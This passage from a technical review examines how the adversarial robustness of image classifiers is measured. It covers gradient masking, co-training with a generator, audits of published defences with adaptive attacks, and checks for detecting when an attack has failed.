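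Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose an explanation that resembles label leaking. They argue that FGSM perturbations on a collapsed network share a pattern for each class, and that the network treats this pattern like a backdoor trigger, which is a pattern planted to make a network give a chosen answer. One of their collapsed networks had 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD and AutoAttack. They then added a training term that favours perturbations unlike the average for their class. The network no longer collapsed, which supports their explanation. It kept 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, but only 14.8% under AutoAttack.

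### Networks that keep their robustness under other attacks

Multi-step PGD training usually holds up much better. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with more than twenty methods and tested each result with ten-step PGD and AutoAttack. Each figure is an average over three runs:

| Training method | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
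| PGD | 48.4% | 44.3% | 4.0 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 55.1% | 50.5% | 4.6 |
| N-FGSM (one step, extra noise) | 53.6% | 47.8% | 5.9 |
| LIET (one step) | 56.7% | 50.0% | 6.7 |
| ELLE (one step, penalises curvature) | 50.7% | 32.5% | 18.3 |

When AutoAttack replaced PGD as the test, the networks trained with PGD lost less accuracy than the one-step methods in the table, the opposite of what we would expect if PGD favoured them. LIET led PGD with averaged weights by 1.6 points under ten-step PGD but trailed it by half a point under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD had, if anything, underrated the PGD-trained network.

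ELLE's average hides a large difference between runs under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25 points, compared with 3.5 under ten-step PGD. These figures would fit two runs with about 47% under AutoAttack and one with about 3%, even though PGD gave similar results for all three.

The way Pan and Yao selected networks may have contributed to such gaps. From each run, they kept the version that did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images. This is standard practice, but it fits every network to PGD to some extent, including those that never trained on it.

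Exact values for small networks give similar results. Wong and colleagues trained one MNIST network with FGSM from random starts and another with PGD, then used MIPVerify's method to compute each network's exact robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.1. The FGSM-trained network scored 96.8% and the PGD-trained one 96.7%. Testing with PGD had reversed the order, at 97.5% and 97.7%, but these gaps amount to only about 10 to 20 images out of 10,000. The exact values show that training with FGSM, a weak attack, had produced real robustness.

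A large gap between two attacks may also have nothing to do with training. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with l-infinity PGD. Its accuracy was 81% under 1,000 steps of l2 PGD at size 0.25 but 11% under DeepFool, listed at the same size. DeepFool normally has no size limit, so its perturbations were probably larger than 0.25. That is a more likely explanation than PGD missing adversarial examples for 70% of the images.

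Testing with the training attack therefore risks inflating the score, and the size of the risk depends on the attack. One-step attacks rely on a single gradient, and training can make that gradient misleading without making the network robust. This is harder to do with ten-step PGD, though Marro and Lombardi, using exact margins, found that even a varied pool of attacks had a slightly larger excess on PGD-trained networks. An evaluator can't tell from the training recipe alone whether a score is inflated. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, the same recipe produced, within a single epoch, both a network whose robustness was measured fairly and one whose robustness was badly mismeasured.

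### Training on an estimated distance

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training trains a classifier to increase its estimated adversarial distances directly. Ding, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *MMA Training* (2018), partly because ordinary adversarial training uses one perturbation size for every image, although margins differ between images. For each correctly classified training image, MMA training searches for the nearest adversarial example by running PGD and then using binary search along the perturbation to locate the decision boundary. It then updates the model to lower the loss at that point. Once an image's distance exceeds a chosen maximum, the model is no longer trained to increase it.

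The reason this can increase the margin is easiest to see with two labels. Let F be the network's output, positive for the correct label and zero at the boundary, and let x* be the nearest boundary point. If a small change in the weights raises F at x* by an amount r, the boundary near x* moves away from the image, and the margin grows by about

r / ‖∇F(x*)‖,

where the gradient's size is measured in the dual norm. For a linear classifier, raising the offset by r gives exactly this increase.

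The formula requires x* to be the nearest boundary point. If PGD stops at a more distant part of the boundary, the update may push that part away and leave the nearest part where it was. The estimated distance then grows while the margin does not. Ordinary adversarial training has the same risk, but MMA training optimises almost the same quantity that an evaluator would report as the score.

Ding and colleagues therefore tested with PGD at a range of perturbation sizes, adversarial examples transferred from other networks, and an attack that estimates gradients from random probes. The transferred examples and random probes can reveal gradient masking if they succeed where PGD fails. If they don't, masking is less likely but remains possible, because both are usually weaker than PGD when a network's gradients are informative. The main comparison still depended on PGD, which was also the core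 of the search used in training.

### Perturbation types absent from training

Some researchers also test networks with kinds of perturbation not used in training, such as a different norm, a slight rotation or simulated snow. The usual objection is that these tests measure a different kind of robustness. A network's l1 and l-infinity margins, for example, are different quantities, so a poor l1 result doesn't show that anyone overestimated the l-infinity margin.

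The objection is correct, and Garaev and colleagues' results illustrate it. They tested two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with l2 PGD and the other with l-infinity PGD:

| Training | l2 PGD, size 0.5 | l-infinity PGD, size 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| l2 PGD | 75% | 54% |
| l-infinity PGD | 66% | 68% |

Each network does best in the norm used to train it. Overfitting to the training attack would produce this pattern, but it could equally appear if margins were measured exactly, because the two kinds of training may enlarge different margins. A grid of training and test attacks can separate these explanations only if all its test attacks measure the same kind of margin.

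Garaev and colleagues conclude that l-infinity attacks are more dangerous than l2 attacks, but that conclusion depends on the perturbation sizes they chose. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.025 gives an l2 length of about 1.4, nearly three times the 0.5 allowed in the l2 test.

An attack designed for another norm can still help estimate robustness in the original norm if the evaluator measures its adversarial examples in the original norm. An adversarial example found by an l2 attack also has an l-infinity distance, which is a valid upper bound on the l-infinity margin. The bound is often loose, because l2 attacks don't minimize the largest change. But it takes almost no extra computation, and it may be useful when the l-infinity attacks all fail for the same reason.

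Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that increasing a classifier's robustness to perturbations in one norm can reduce its robustness in another. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and many weak features, each only slightly related to the label. A small l-infinity perturbation can shift all the weak features at once, so a classifier that resists it has to rely on the strong feature. But an l1 perturbation of size 2 can flip the strong feature, so no classifier in this example can resist both perturbations well.

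They also found that training an MNIST network against gradient attacks in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms together led to gradient masking, and the network reached only about 50% robust accuracy. An attack used to measure robustness in a new norm may therefore not work properly, as Croce and Hein's trouble with PGD on another MNIST network also showed.

If developers claim that a network is robust in general, unfamiliar perturbations test that claim directly. The difficulty is combining the results, because 40% accuracy may be good against one kind of perturbation and poor against another. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, proposed a score that compares each network with specialists trained against the test attack:

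score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the specialists' accuracies),

with both sums taken over the same range of perturbation sizes. If a network scores 60%, 40% and 20% at three sizes where the specialists score 80%, 60% and 40%, the result is 100 × 120/180, or about 67. Their attacks included the usual norms as well as elastic distortion, JPEG compression, fog and snow. They found that robustness to l-infinity attacks gave a narrow picture of how networks handled the others.

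The specialists' accuracies come from the diagonal of the grid. If a specialist has learned to mislead its training attack, its accuracy is too large a denominator, and every other network's score against that attack is too low. This doesn't change how the networks rank against that attack, since they all share the denominator, but it can change how they rank in an average over several attacks by giving the affected attack less weight.

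A later version of the work, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023), introduced eighteen new attacks for ImageNet and dropped the specialists from its main score. That score is the average accuracy over a core set of eight attacks. It no longer depends on how well the specialists were measured, but it doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each attack. The average also depends on the chosen perturbation sizes, and an attack that leaves every network near 0% or near its ordinary accuracy does little to distinguish them.

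## A comparison that kept the training method's own attack out of the scoring

Tibo and colleagues trained image classifiers together with a network that generates adversarial examples, then scored the classifiers with other attacks. They published the work in 2020, then revised the training loss and retrained the networks in 2021. They tried to be fair to rival methods, and they reported which attack found each nearest adversarial example so others can check how well they succeeded.

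### A definition that names no attack

The paper's definition of robustness rests on two postulates. First, robustness is separate from accuracy, so a classifier that gives every input the same label is as robust as possible. Second, robustness depends only on the classifier and the classification problem, not on the algorithm used to measure it, so an attack's success rate and a CLEVER score both only approximate it.

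Let ρ(x, ε) be the probability that a point drawn uniformly from the ball of radius ε around x gets the same label as x. For adversarial robustness, the ball counts as 1 if ρ is exactly 1 and as 0 otherwise, so a ball in which 1% of points have another label counts as 0. If the classifier picks the highest of several continuous outputs, ρ is 1 exactly when no point in the ball has another label, because any such point would be surrounded by a small region of points whose labels also differ from that of x.

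Adding up the balls that count gives the margin:

∫ 1[ρ(x, ε) = 1] dε = margin(x), for ε from 0 to d,

where d is the largest possible distance between two inputs. Averaging over inputs drawn from the data gives the average margin, which is also the area under the margin curve of Göpfert and colleagues. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so d is √784 = 28 in the l2 norm, and a classifier that always answers "3" scores 28.

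The same framework covers random corruption if ρ replaces the yes-or-no count, and it then gives a lower bound on accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of inputs, and random perturbations change the true label of 1% of inputs and the classifier's label on 3%. Its accuracy on the perturbed inputs is then at least 95 − 1 − 3 = 91%.

### Training a classifier and a generator together

The generator g is a convolutional network that takes an image x and returns an altered image g(x). Write p for the classifier's probabilities, i for its label at x, and j for the label with the second-highest probability at g(x). The generator learns to minimise

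½‖g(x) − x‖² + max(pᵢ(g(x)) − pⱼ(g(x)), 0).

The squared distance keeps the altered image close to the original. The other term is positive while the classifier predicts i and zero once it predicts another label. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a similar sum, but it solves a separate problem for each image and searches for the best constant. The generator learns one rule for all images with a fixed constant, and its loss uses probabilities instead of logits.

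The classifier, for an image with true label y, learns to minimise

−log p_y(x) + λ · CE(p(x), p(g(x))) / (1 + ‖x − g(x)‖²).

The logarithm is the usual training loss. CE is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities at x and at g(x), which is large when the classifier confidently gives different answers. The denominator gives more weight to close adversarial examples, so a given disagreement counts twice as much at a distance near 0 as at a distance of 1. The constant λ balances robustness against accuracy.

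Training alternates between the two networks, one small batch of images at a time. The generated images are fixed while the classifier trains, so it can reduce the penalty only by making its outputs at x and g(x) more alike, not by moving g(x) farther from x. This tends to push the decision boundary past g(x), and the generator then has to learn to produce images that cross the new boundary. Each example takes a single pass through the generator, which is much less computation than running PGD on every batch.

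The 2020 version used a different robustness term, which subtracted λ times the distance divided by the cross-entropy. This reward can grow without limit as the cross-entropy approaches zero.

As written, the generator's loss stops rewarding it for fooling the classifier once the classifier is fairly robust, which matters for scoring. Leaving the image unchanged gives a loss of at most 1, because the difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. An adversarial example at an l2 distance of 2 gives a loss of ½ × 2² = 2. The break-even distance is √2, or about 1.41. If an image's margin is larger than that, the generator gets a lower loss by not producing an adversarial example.

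### Scoring without the generator

A score based on the generator alone would therefore have favoured the co-trained classifier, because the classifier had been trained to resist that generator and the generator's training gave little reward for finding distant adversarial examples. Tibo and colleagues instead ran FGSM, PGD and a third attack, called BG, on every test image. They used binary search to move each result closer to the original image along the segment joining the two, assuming that the segment crosses only one decision boundary, and kept the nearest of the three points.

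Leaving the generator out of this pool is different from refusing to score with it alone. Including it could only have lowered the co-trained network's score or left it unchanged, so omitting it can even help the method's developers.

### The BG attack and the rival training method

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) introduced both BG and the rival training method in the comparison. BG computes the gradient of the logit gap between the original label and each other label. It treats the gap as linear and finds the shortest perturbation that closes it while keeping every pixel value valid.

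Suppose an image has two pixels, at 0.9 and 0.5, and a logit gap of 0.5. The gap shrinks by 2 per unit increase in the first pixel and by 1 per unit increase in the second. The shortest path to a gap of zero ends at (1.1, 0.6), which is not a valid image because the first pixel exceeds 1. Clipping it to (1.0, 0.6) leaves a gap of 0.2. BG accounts for the limit when it computes the step and returns (1.0, 0.8), which closes the gap at an l2 distance of 0.32. For the l2 norm, the solution moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient until the pixel reaches its limit. Sorting the pixels by when they reach their limits makes the solution fast to compute.

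A real network isn't linear, so the result may fall short of the decision boundary or overshoot it. BG corrects this with a binary search over the size of the gap it tries to close, but it uses only the gradients at the original image. For the classifier that takes its label from the sign of x₁² + x₂ − 1, BG goes straight from (0, 0) to (0, 1), as DeepFool does, and misses the closer boundary points on either side.

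The rival method, Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, comes from a proof about margins. Hein and Andriushchenko proved the lower bound that CLEVER later tried to estimate by sampling. Smaller gradients of the logit gap give a larger bound, so they added this penalty to the training loss:

Ω = average of ‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_m(x)‖² over the training images x and all pairs of labels l and m,

where f_l is the logit of label l. The penalty doesn't involve generating adversarial examples, and they stressed that their guarantees hold against any attack. It does, however, shrink the same gradient differences that BG follows.

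This overlap matters less because a binary search corrects BG's linear estimate of the distance. If the logit gap is 1 and training cuts its gradient from 1 to 0.25, the linear estimate rises from 1 to 4. If the boundary in that direction is still at 1, the binary search brings the estimate back to 1. The penalty can distort BG's estimate only by changing the direction of the gradient, for example by flattening the network around an image so that the remaining gradient no longer points to the nearest boundary.

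Hein and Andriushchenko also measured their networks with BG, but for networks with one hidden layer they computed proven lower bounds on the adversarial distance as well. On MNIST, Cross-Lipschitz regularisation raised both the BG distances and the lower bounds, which is good evidence of a real improvement. On CIFAR-10 with image augmentation, it did well on the BG distances without clearly improving the lower bounds. This could be because the bounds are loose, or because BG overestimates the minimum distance by more for the regularised networks.

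### Three networks at nearly equal accuracy

Tibo and colleagues compared plain training, Cross-Lipschitz regularisation and co-training on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing). The three networks for each dataset had the same architecture. Their definition of robustness does not include accuracy, so they needed to compare networks of similar accuracy. For each of the other two methods, they chose the λ that brought test accuracy closest to that of plain training. In the 2021 version, the three accuracies were within 0.8 percentage points on every dataset. On MNIST, the co-trained network was more accurate than the plain one, at 99.49% against 99.42%.

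Matching accuracy this way removes one source of unfairness but may introduce another, because the λ that changes accuracy least may also change robustness very little. For one image of the digit 1, apparently from MNIST, BG's l2 distance was 1.154 on the plain network, 1.186 on the Cross-Lipschitz network (only 3% more) and 3.629 on the co-trained one. In Hein and Andriushchenko's own experiments with deeper CIFAR-10 networks, Cross-Lipschitz regularisation increased BG distances by a factor of two to three compared with weight decay and dropout, with slightly lower accuracy. One image isn't enough to show that the Cross-Lipschitz network was too weakly regularised here, but plotting robustness against accuracy for every λ would have settled the question.

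Tibo and colleagues concluded from the areas under their curves that co-training makes networks more robust with almost no change in accuracy. The 2020 version also gives areas for a separate test on Fashion-MNIST, where the co-trained network scored 1.060 and a network trained to resist only perturbations that resemble natural data scored 0.471. The co-trained network's average adversarial distance was therefore more than double the other's, although the other network was trained for a different goal and was slightly more accurate, at 94.04% against 93.29%.

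### Which attack set the score

The table gives the percentage of inputs for which BG or PGD found the nearest adversarial example in the 2021 version. FGSM found the rest, at most about 7%.

| Dataset | Plain: BG | Plain: PGD | Cross-Lipschitz: BG | Cross-Lipschitz: PGD | Co-trained: BG | Co-trained: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.84 | 1.58 | 71.92 | 27.20 | 13.68 | 85.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.78 | 0.22 | 99.96 | 0.04 | 98.77 | 1.23 |
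| SVHN | 93.53 | 0.09 | 92.78 | 0.01 | 92.78 | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.17 | 0.65 | 92.46 | 0.51 | 82.43 | 11.29 |

Tibo and colleagues observed that most of the nearest examples came from BG, and they described the rival Cross-Lipschitz method as designed to defend against BG. If both points held everywhere, any bias in the scoring would have favoured the Cross-Lipschitz method.

On MNIST, the exception is the paper's own co-trained network, for which BG found the nearest adversarial example for only 13.68% of inputs. PGD determined the score for nearly all the others. Cross-Lipschitz regularisation also weakened BG relative to PGD, as expected of a method that targets BG's gradients, but co-training weakened it far more. Scoring with BG alone would probably have favoured the co-trained network.

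The percentages also show that, for at least 83% of the MNIST inputs, BG did best on the plain network and PGD did best on the co-trained one. Co-training must therefore have increased BG's excess relative to PGD's on those inputs, though the table doesn't show by how much.

The 2020 networks followed the same pattern, although they used a different loss. On MNIST, BG's share was 98.32% for plain training and 85.11% for Cross-Lipschitz regularisation. For co-training, BG's share was 25.65% and PGD's was 73.14%.

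A likely explanation is that co-training made the gradients at the original images less useful. BG relies entirely on those gradients, while PGD computes new ones at each step. Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar contrast in networks trained against a one-step attack, and training against a generator that alters each image in one pass could have a similar effect. PGD's success shows that the pool corrected at least part of the resulting error, though the distances PGD found may still be well above the margin.

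The digit with a BG distance of 3.629 therefore poorly illustrates the co-trained network's advantage. If it is an MNIST image, PGD probably found a closer adversarial example. The networks would still be ranked correctly for that digit unless BG had overestimated the margin about threefold, but the ratio between them is probably exaggerated.

On CIFAR-10, the claim about BG holds, but the other attacks in the pool contributed little. BG found the nearest example for at least about 99% of inputs on every network, so the score depended almost entirely on a single gradient-based direction for each competing label. PGD should often find closer examples than such an attack if its settings suit the task. The paper doesn't give PGD's norm, perturbation size or number of steps, and a run designed for l-infinity perturbations or a large fixed budget would be poorly suited to finding close examples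 in l2.

The SVHN figures also need caution because all three attack shares are identical to two decimal places for the Cross-Lipschitz and co-trained networks, which is very unlikely for two different networks. The shares differed between the networks in the 2020 version, so one set of the 2021 figures is probably a copying error.

### Missing rivals and attacks

The comparison included no network trained on PGD examples, although Tibo and colleagues named this as an existing approach and offered co-training partly as a less computationally demanding alternative. It therefore can't show whether co-training is as good as PGD training. Including such a network would also have tested the scoring rule, because PGD would have been used both to train that network and to score it, and the scoring would have relied on BG and FGSM to find whatever PGD missed.

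Stronger attacks were available, including Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, which were several years old, and FAB, which Croce and Hein had published in 2019. All three search for small l2 perturbations and, unlike BG, recompute gradients during the search. Marro and Lombardi measured an 11% error for PGD alone on small MNIST networks. An error of that size would barely affect a threefold difference, but it could reverse a close comparison, and nobody has shown that PGD is equally accurate on co-trained networks.

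There was also no attack designed for co-training. An obvious one would be to freeze the finished classifier and train a new generator against it, with a larger constant on the label term so that finding distant adversarial examples still improves the generator's objective. The original generator trained against a classifier that changed after every batch, whereas a new one could train against the fixed classifier until it stopped improving. Evaluators could train a separate generator for each of the three networks, add its examples to that network's pool and keep the nearest result. This would turn the training method's own idea into an attack without giving the co-trained network an advantage.

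The comparison shows that three standard attacks needed larger perturbations to fool the co-trained networks than to fool their rivals, and that the co-trained networks' scores did not come from testing them with their own generator. Proving that the co-trained networks are more robust would take a certified lower bound above the rivals' scores, which would have been difficult to obtain. Hein and Andriushchenko derived their bound only for networks with one hidden layer, while a single convolutional layer in the MNIST classifier has 28 × 28 × 128, or about 100,000, units.

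## Re-examinations of published defences with purpose-built attacks

Tibo and colleagues tested co-training only with general-purpose attacks. An adaptive attack targets one defence and uses full knowledge of how it works. Researchers have built such attacks for many defences published by other teams, and case by case they have typically found lower robust accuracy than the developers reported.

### Two audits

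In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, except for two that offered proofs. Seven of the nine methods caused gradient masking, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two, PGD training and a related method, were as robust as their developers had claimed.

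Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from ICLR and two similar conferences. They wanted each defence to illustrate a different idea, so they included only one of any two they expected to fail in the same way. Their attacks showed that all thirteen were less robust than claimed.

The table gives six of the results as robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity perturbation size of about 8/255. The exceptions are the resizing defence, which was tested on ImageNet, and the diverse ensemble, which was attacked at a smaller size of 0.01.

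| Defence | Audit | Published | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans each image first | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |

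Thermometer encoding is a clear example of a training attack distorting a comparison. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so a small change to the pixel usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. The developers designed an attack for these codes, trained the network against seven steps of it, and measured 80% robust accuracy with the same attack. Athalye and colleagues designed an attack that used the real encoding to compute the network's output but a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 30%.

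Ordinary PGD training reaches about 50% accuracy at this perturbation size, so thermometer encoding fell from about 30 points above it to about 20 points below. The original results included a warning sign. Adversarial examples computed on a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%, a larger drop than the developers' own attack achieved with full access to the defended network.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same reversal in other defences that developers had combined with adversarial training. Their attack reduced the robust accuracy of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, from 50% to 32%, while adversarial training alone gives the same architecture over 40%. They suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst perturbations, so the network never learned to resist them.

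### Why the original tests failed

Carelessness is only part of the explanation, because by 2020 the developers of nearly all new defences had tested them with some adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018.

Existing attacks were enough to break the diverse ensemble. Its developers had run PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the maximum allowed perturbation, so a pixel starting from its original value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps brought it to 10%, and attacking each image three times brought it to 7%. Brendel and Bethge's attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images. The developers had tried many attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD and likely to fail together.

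The resizing defence changes an image's size and position at random before the network classifies it, so a perturbation that works for one draw may not work for the next. Its developers attacked a small fixed set of draws and dismissed anything larger as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step of their attack. Accuracy fell to zero even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

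In k-winners-take-all, each layer keeps its largest values and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps constantly and the gradient at any one point gives almost no information about the loss elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random nearby points.

An attack can also optimise the wrong objective. One defence had a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct detector gives 2 and the best wrong one gives 1. A perturbation that raises both by 3 increases the attack's objective from 1 to 4, but the correct class still wins by 5 to 4. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to hold because its developers seemed to have done everything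 right. When they instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the others, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

They concluded that developers too often reuse an attack that beat an earlier defence without asking what would beat the new one. Their own attacks used only known techniques and were usually simpler than the ones they replaced.

### What case reports cannot show

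Seven failures out of nine is the failure rate for one conference in one year. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences for the variety of their ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for any population.

Nobody knows how common such failures are among the many defences that no one has re-examined. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, searched ten years of papers for defences to test AI agents on. Using a deliberately generous filter, they found 1,652 possible defence papers. After removing those without code and those that closely resembled others, they had 211, and they could get the code from only 46 to run. They count just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work has shown to be ineffective.

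The published cases are probably not typical. As Carlini and colleagues point out, researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to report failures that affect many defences at once. An analyst who fails to break a defence has even less to publish. On the other hand, many of the unexamined defences are variants of adversarial training, which has a better record than most. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, though it scales poorly to large models and gives little protection against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

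A revised figure is also only an upper estimate. The 37% for the detector defence could fall again.

### Equal treatment or equal strength

To rank classifiers by margin, the attacks need to overestimate every classifier's margin by an equally small amount. Identical attacks with identical settings won't do this if one classifier is harder to attack for reasons unrelated to its margin. Using an attack built for that classifier and ordinary PGD on another can therefore be justified, even though the comparison looks unfair.

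There are good reasons to test every classifier with the same attacks, fixed in advance. Otherwise, every ranking depends partly on trusting the evaluator not to try harder on a classifier they would like to see fail, or stop early on their own classifier. Fixed attacks also let other people repeat the test exactly and compare classifiers published years later on the same terms.

The argument for adaptive attacks is that using the same attack on every classifier equalises the effort but not the error in estimated robustness. That error was 50 points for thermometer encoding and almost nothing for PGD training. Tramèr and colleagues add that a defence can be built to stop any given attack without being robust. Developers therefore benefit from defeating a fixed test, whether or not they intended to.

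Equal computing budgets have the same weakness. Athalye and colleagues imagine two defences that are equally robust, even though generating an adversarial example takes one second on the first and ten on the second. The attack on k-winners-take-all needed about two million gradient computations per image. An evaluator limited to 2,000 queries, as in the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, could not have finished one step of that attack.

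Equal attack strength is the right aim for ranking margins, but nobody knows how to achieve it. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the analyst's skill, patience and interest, which vary more than any PGD setting. Suppose two classifiers both have a true robust accuracy of 40%. An expert spends two weeks attacking the first because it is famous, and lowers its measured robust accuracy to 41%. Nobody designs an attack for the second, and PGD leaves it at 52%, so it appears 11 points more robust than the first.

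A defence can look more robust simply because it is slow to attack, even if evaluators don't mean to neglect it. Tramèr and colleagues stopped early on one defence because each run took so much computation, and for the same reason they tried only their best existing attack on the slower version of ME-Net.

A partial solution is to run each new attack on every classifier that it can run on, and keep the best result for each. A 2026 study of privacy shows why this matters. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct the faces a network was trained on, and developers measure a privacy defence by how often the attack fails. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed the loss and step size of the standard attack and applied the same changes to 13 models, defended and undefended. These are the shares of reconstructions that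 a separate network recognised as the right person, for two of the models:

| Model | Standard attack | Best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% |

Under the standard attack, the defended model leaked about an eighth as much as the undefended one. When each model faced the best attack against it, the defended model leaked about 70% as much. If Smith and colleagues had improved the attack only for the defended model, they would have compared 69.2% for that model with 82.3% for the undefended one, understating the defence's effect.

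Sharing attacks only partly solves the problem. An attack designed around one defence's detector has nothing to target in a network without a detector, and a larger pool of attacks can still produce a worse ranking, as the example with three attacks and two classifiers showed. Evaluators can at least report how much time they spent on each classifier and which attempts failed.

### Checking that an attack works

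An evaluator can look for results that a competent attack could not produce. Athalye and colleagues listed several, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned similar tests into a checklist for developers.

Most of the tests follow from simple logic. An attack should not become less successful when larger perturbations are allowed. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, and an attacker who can see the whole network at least as well as one who can't. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. The guidelines also advise evaluators to add steps until the result stops changing, to repeat attacks from new starting points, and to try attacks that don't use gradients.

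The most useful check may be to test a very large perturbation. The error-correcting-code defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an l-infinity size of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At that size an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The network has to give that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can't be above about 10%. The defence was masking gradients, because its code passed the outputs through a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable. Its developers had seen accuracy fall as the perturbation grew and took this as evidence against masking. Removing part of the chain and using a better loss brought accuracy at the usual size below 20%, and repeated targeted attacks lowered it further.

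These checks work only if developers report enough information to apply them. Another defence in the 2020 audit reportedly detected 71% of adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and measuring how the logits changed. Tramèr and colleagues saw no obvious warning signs in its paper, partly because the paper contained little besides the detection rates. Their attack fooled the classifier every time without triggering the detector.

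*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) automated part of this work. It defined six indicators that software can compute from an attack's run, and matched them to repairs. The indicators detect gradients that are missing or zero, predictions that change at random, and a loss that is still improving when the attack stops. They also detect runs that found an adversarial example but returned a later point that wasn't one, attacks that succeed on a substitute network but fail on the real one, and attacks that fail even with no limit on the perturbation.

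*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) tests attacks by planting adversarial examples and checking whether the attacks find them. For each image, the test picks a point at the edge of the allowed ball and replaces the network's last layer with a new one that has two labels. The new layer gives one label to points close to the image and the other to the planted point. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists within the allowed distance, so an attack that can't find one has failed. The original attacks failed the test for eleven of the thirteen published defences examined, while the stronger attacks that later broke those eleven passed it.

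An evaluator could also use the planted-example test to compare the strength of attacks on different classifiers. They could require each attack to find, say, 95% of the examples planted in its classifier, and keep working on any attack that falls short. This brings the attacks closer to equal strength than using identical settings or relying on an expert's judgement. It doesn't guarantee equal excess, because planting examples changes the classifier's last layer and therefore the problem the attack has to solve, and natural adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones.

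Passing the usual checks is only moderately reassuring. For the detector defence, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 200 and used ten restarts, and accuracy fell by only about one more point. That suggests their attack had converged. But they had beaten the developers' attack by using a better objective, and these checks don't rule out one that is better still.

### An adaptive attack by a defence's own developers

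Recent papers increasingly include this kind of test, though often only for the new method. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) worked with CLIP, a network that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. Prompt tuning leaves CLIP unchanged and learns a few vectors to replace the words around the class name. Their method, ADAPT, adds decoy prompts during training that are meant to absorb patterns that protect against attacks on the training classes but don't help with other classes.

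The paper uses three-step PGD for training and 100-step PGD for testing. It then introduces an attack that uses the decoys to choose three promising wrong classes, runs PGD towards each and keeps the best result. The figures are average robust accuracies over 11 datasets at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Only the base classes, not the new ones, appeared in training. APT is an earlier prompt-tuning method.

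| Method and test | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, PGD | 27.48% | 15.65% |
| ADAPT, adaptive attack | 23.62% | 13.66% |
| APT, PGD | 27.40% | 10.96% |

The drop of almost four points on base classes is small compared with those in the 2018 and 2020 audits, but much larger than ADAPT's 0.08-point lead over APT on those classes. The paper reports the adaptive attack only for ADAPT, so these figures don't show which method is more robust on base classes. Comparing ADAPT's 23.62% with APT's 27.40% would penalise Chen and colleagues for testing their own method harder.

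On new classes, ADAPT still scores higher than APT even though it faced a stronger attack. This is good evidence for the ranking but not proof, because an even stronger attack might lower ADAPT's figure below APT's.

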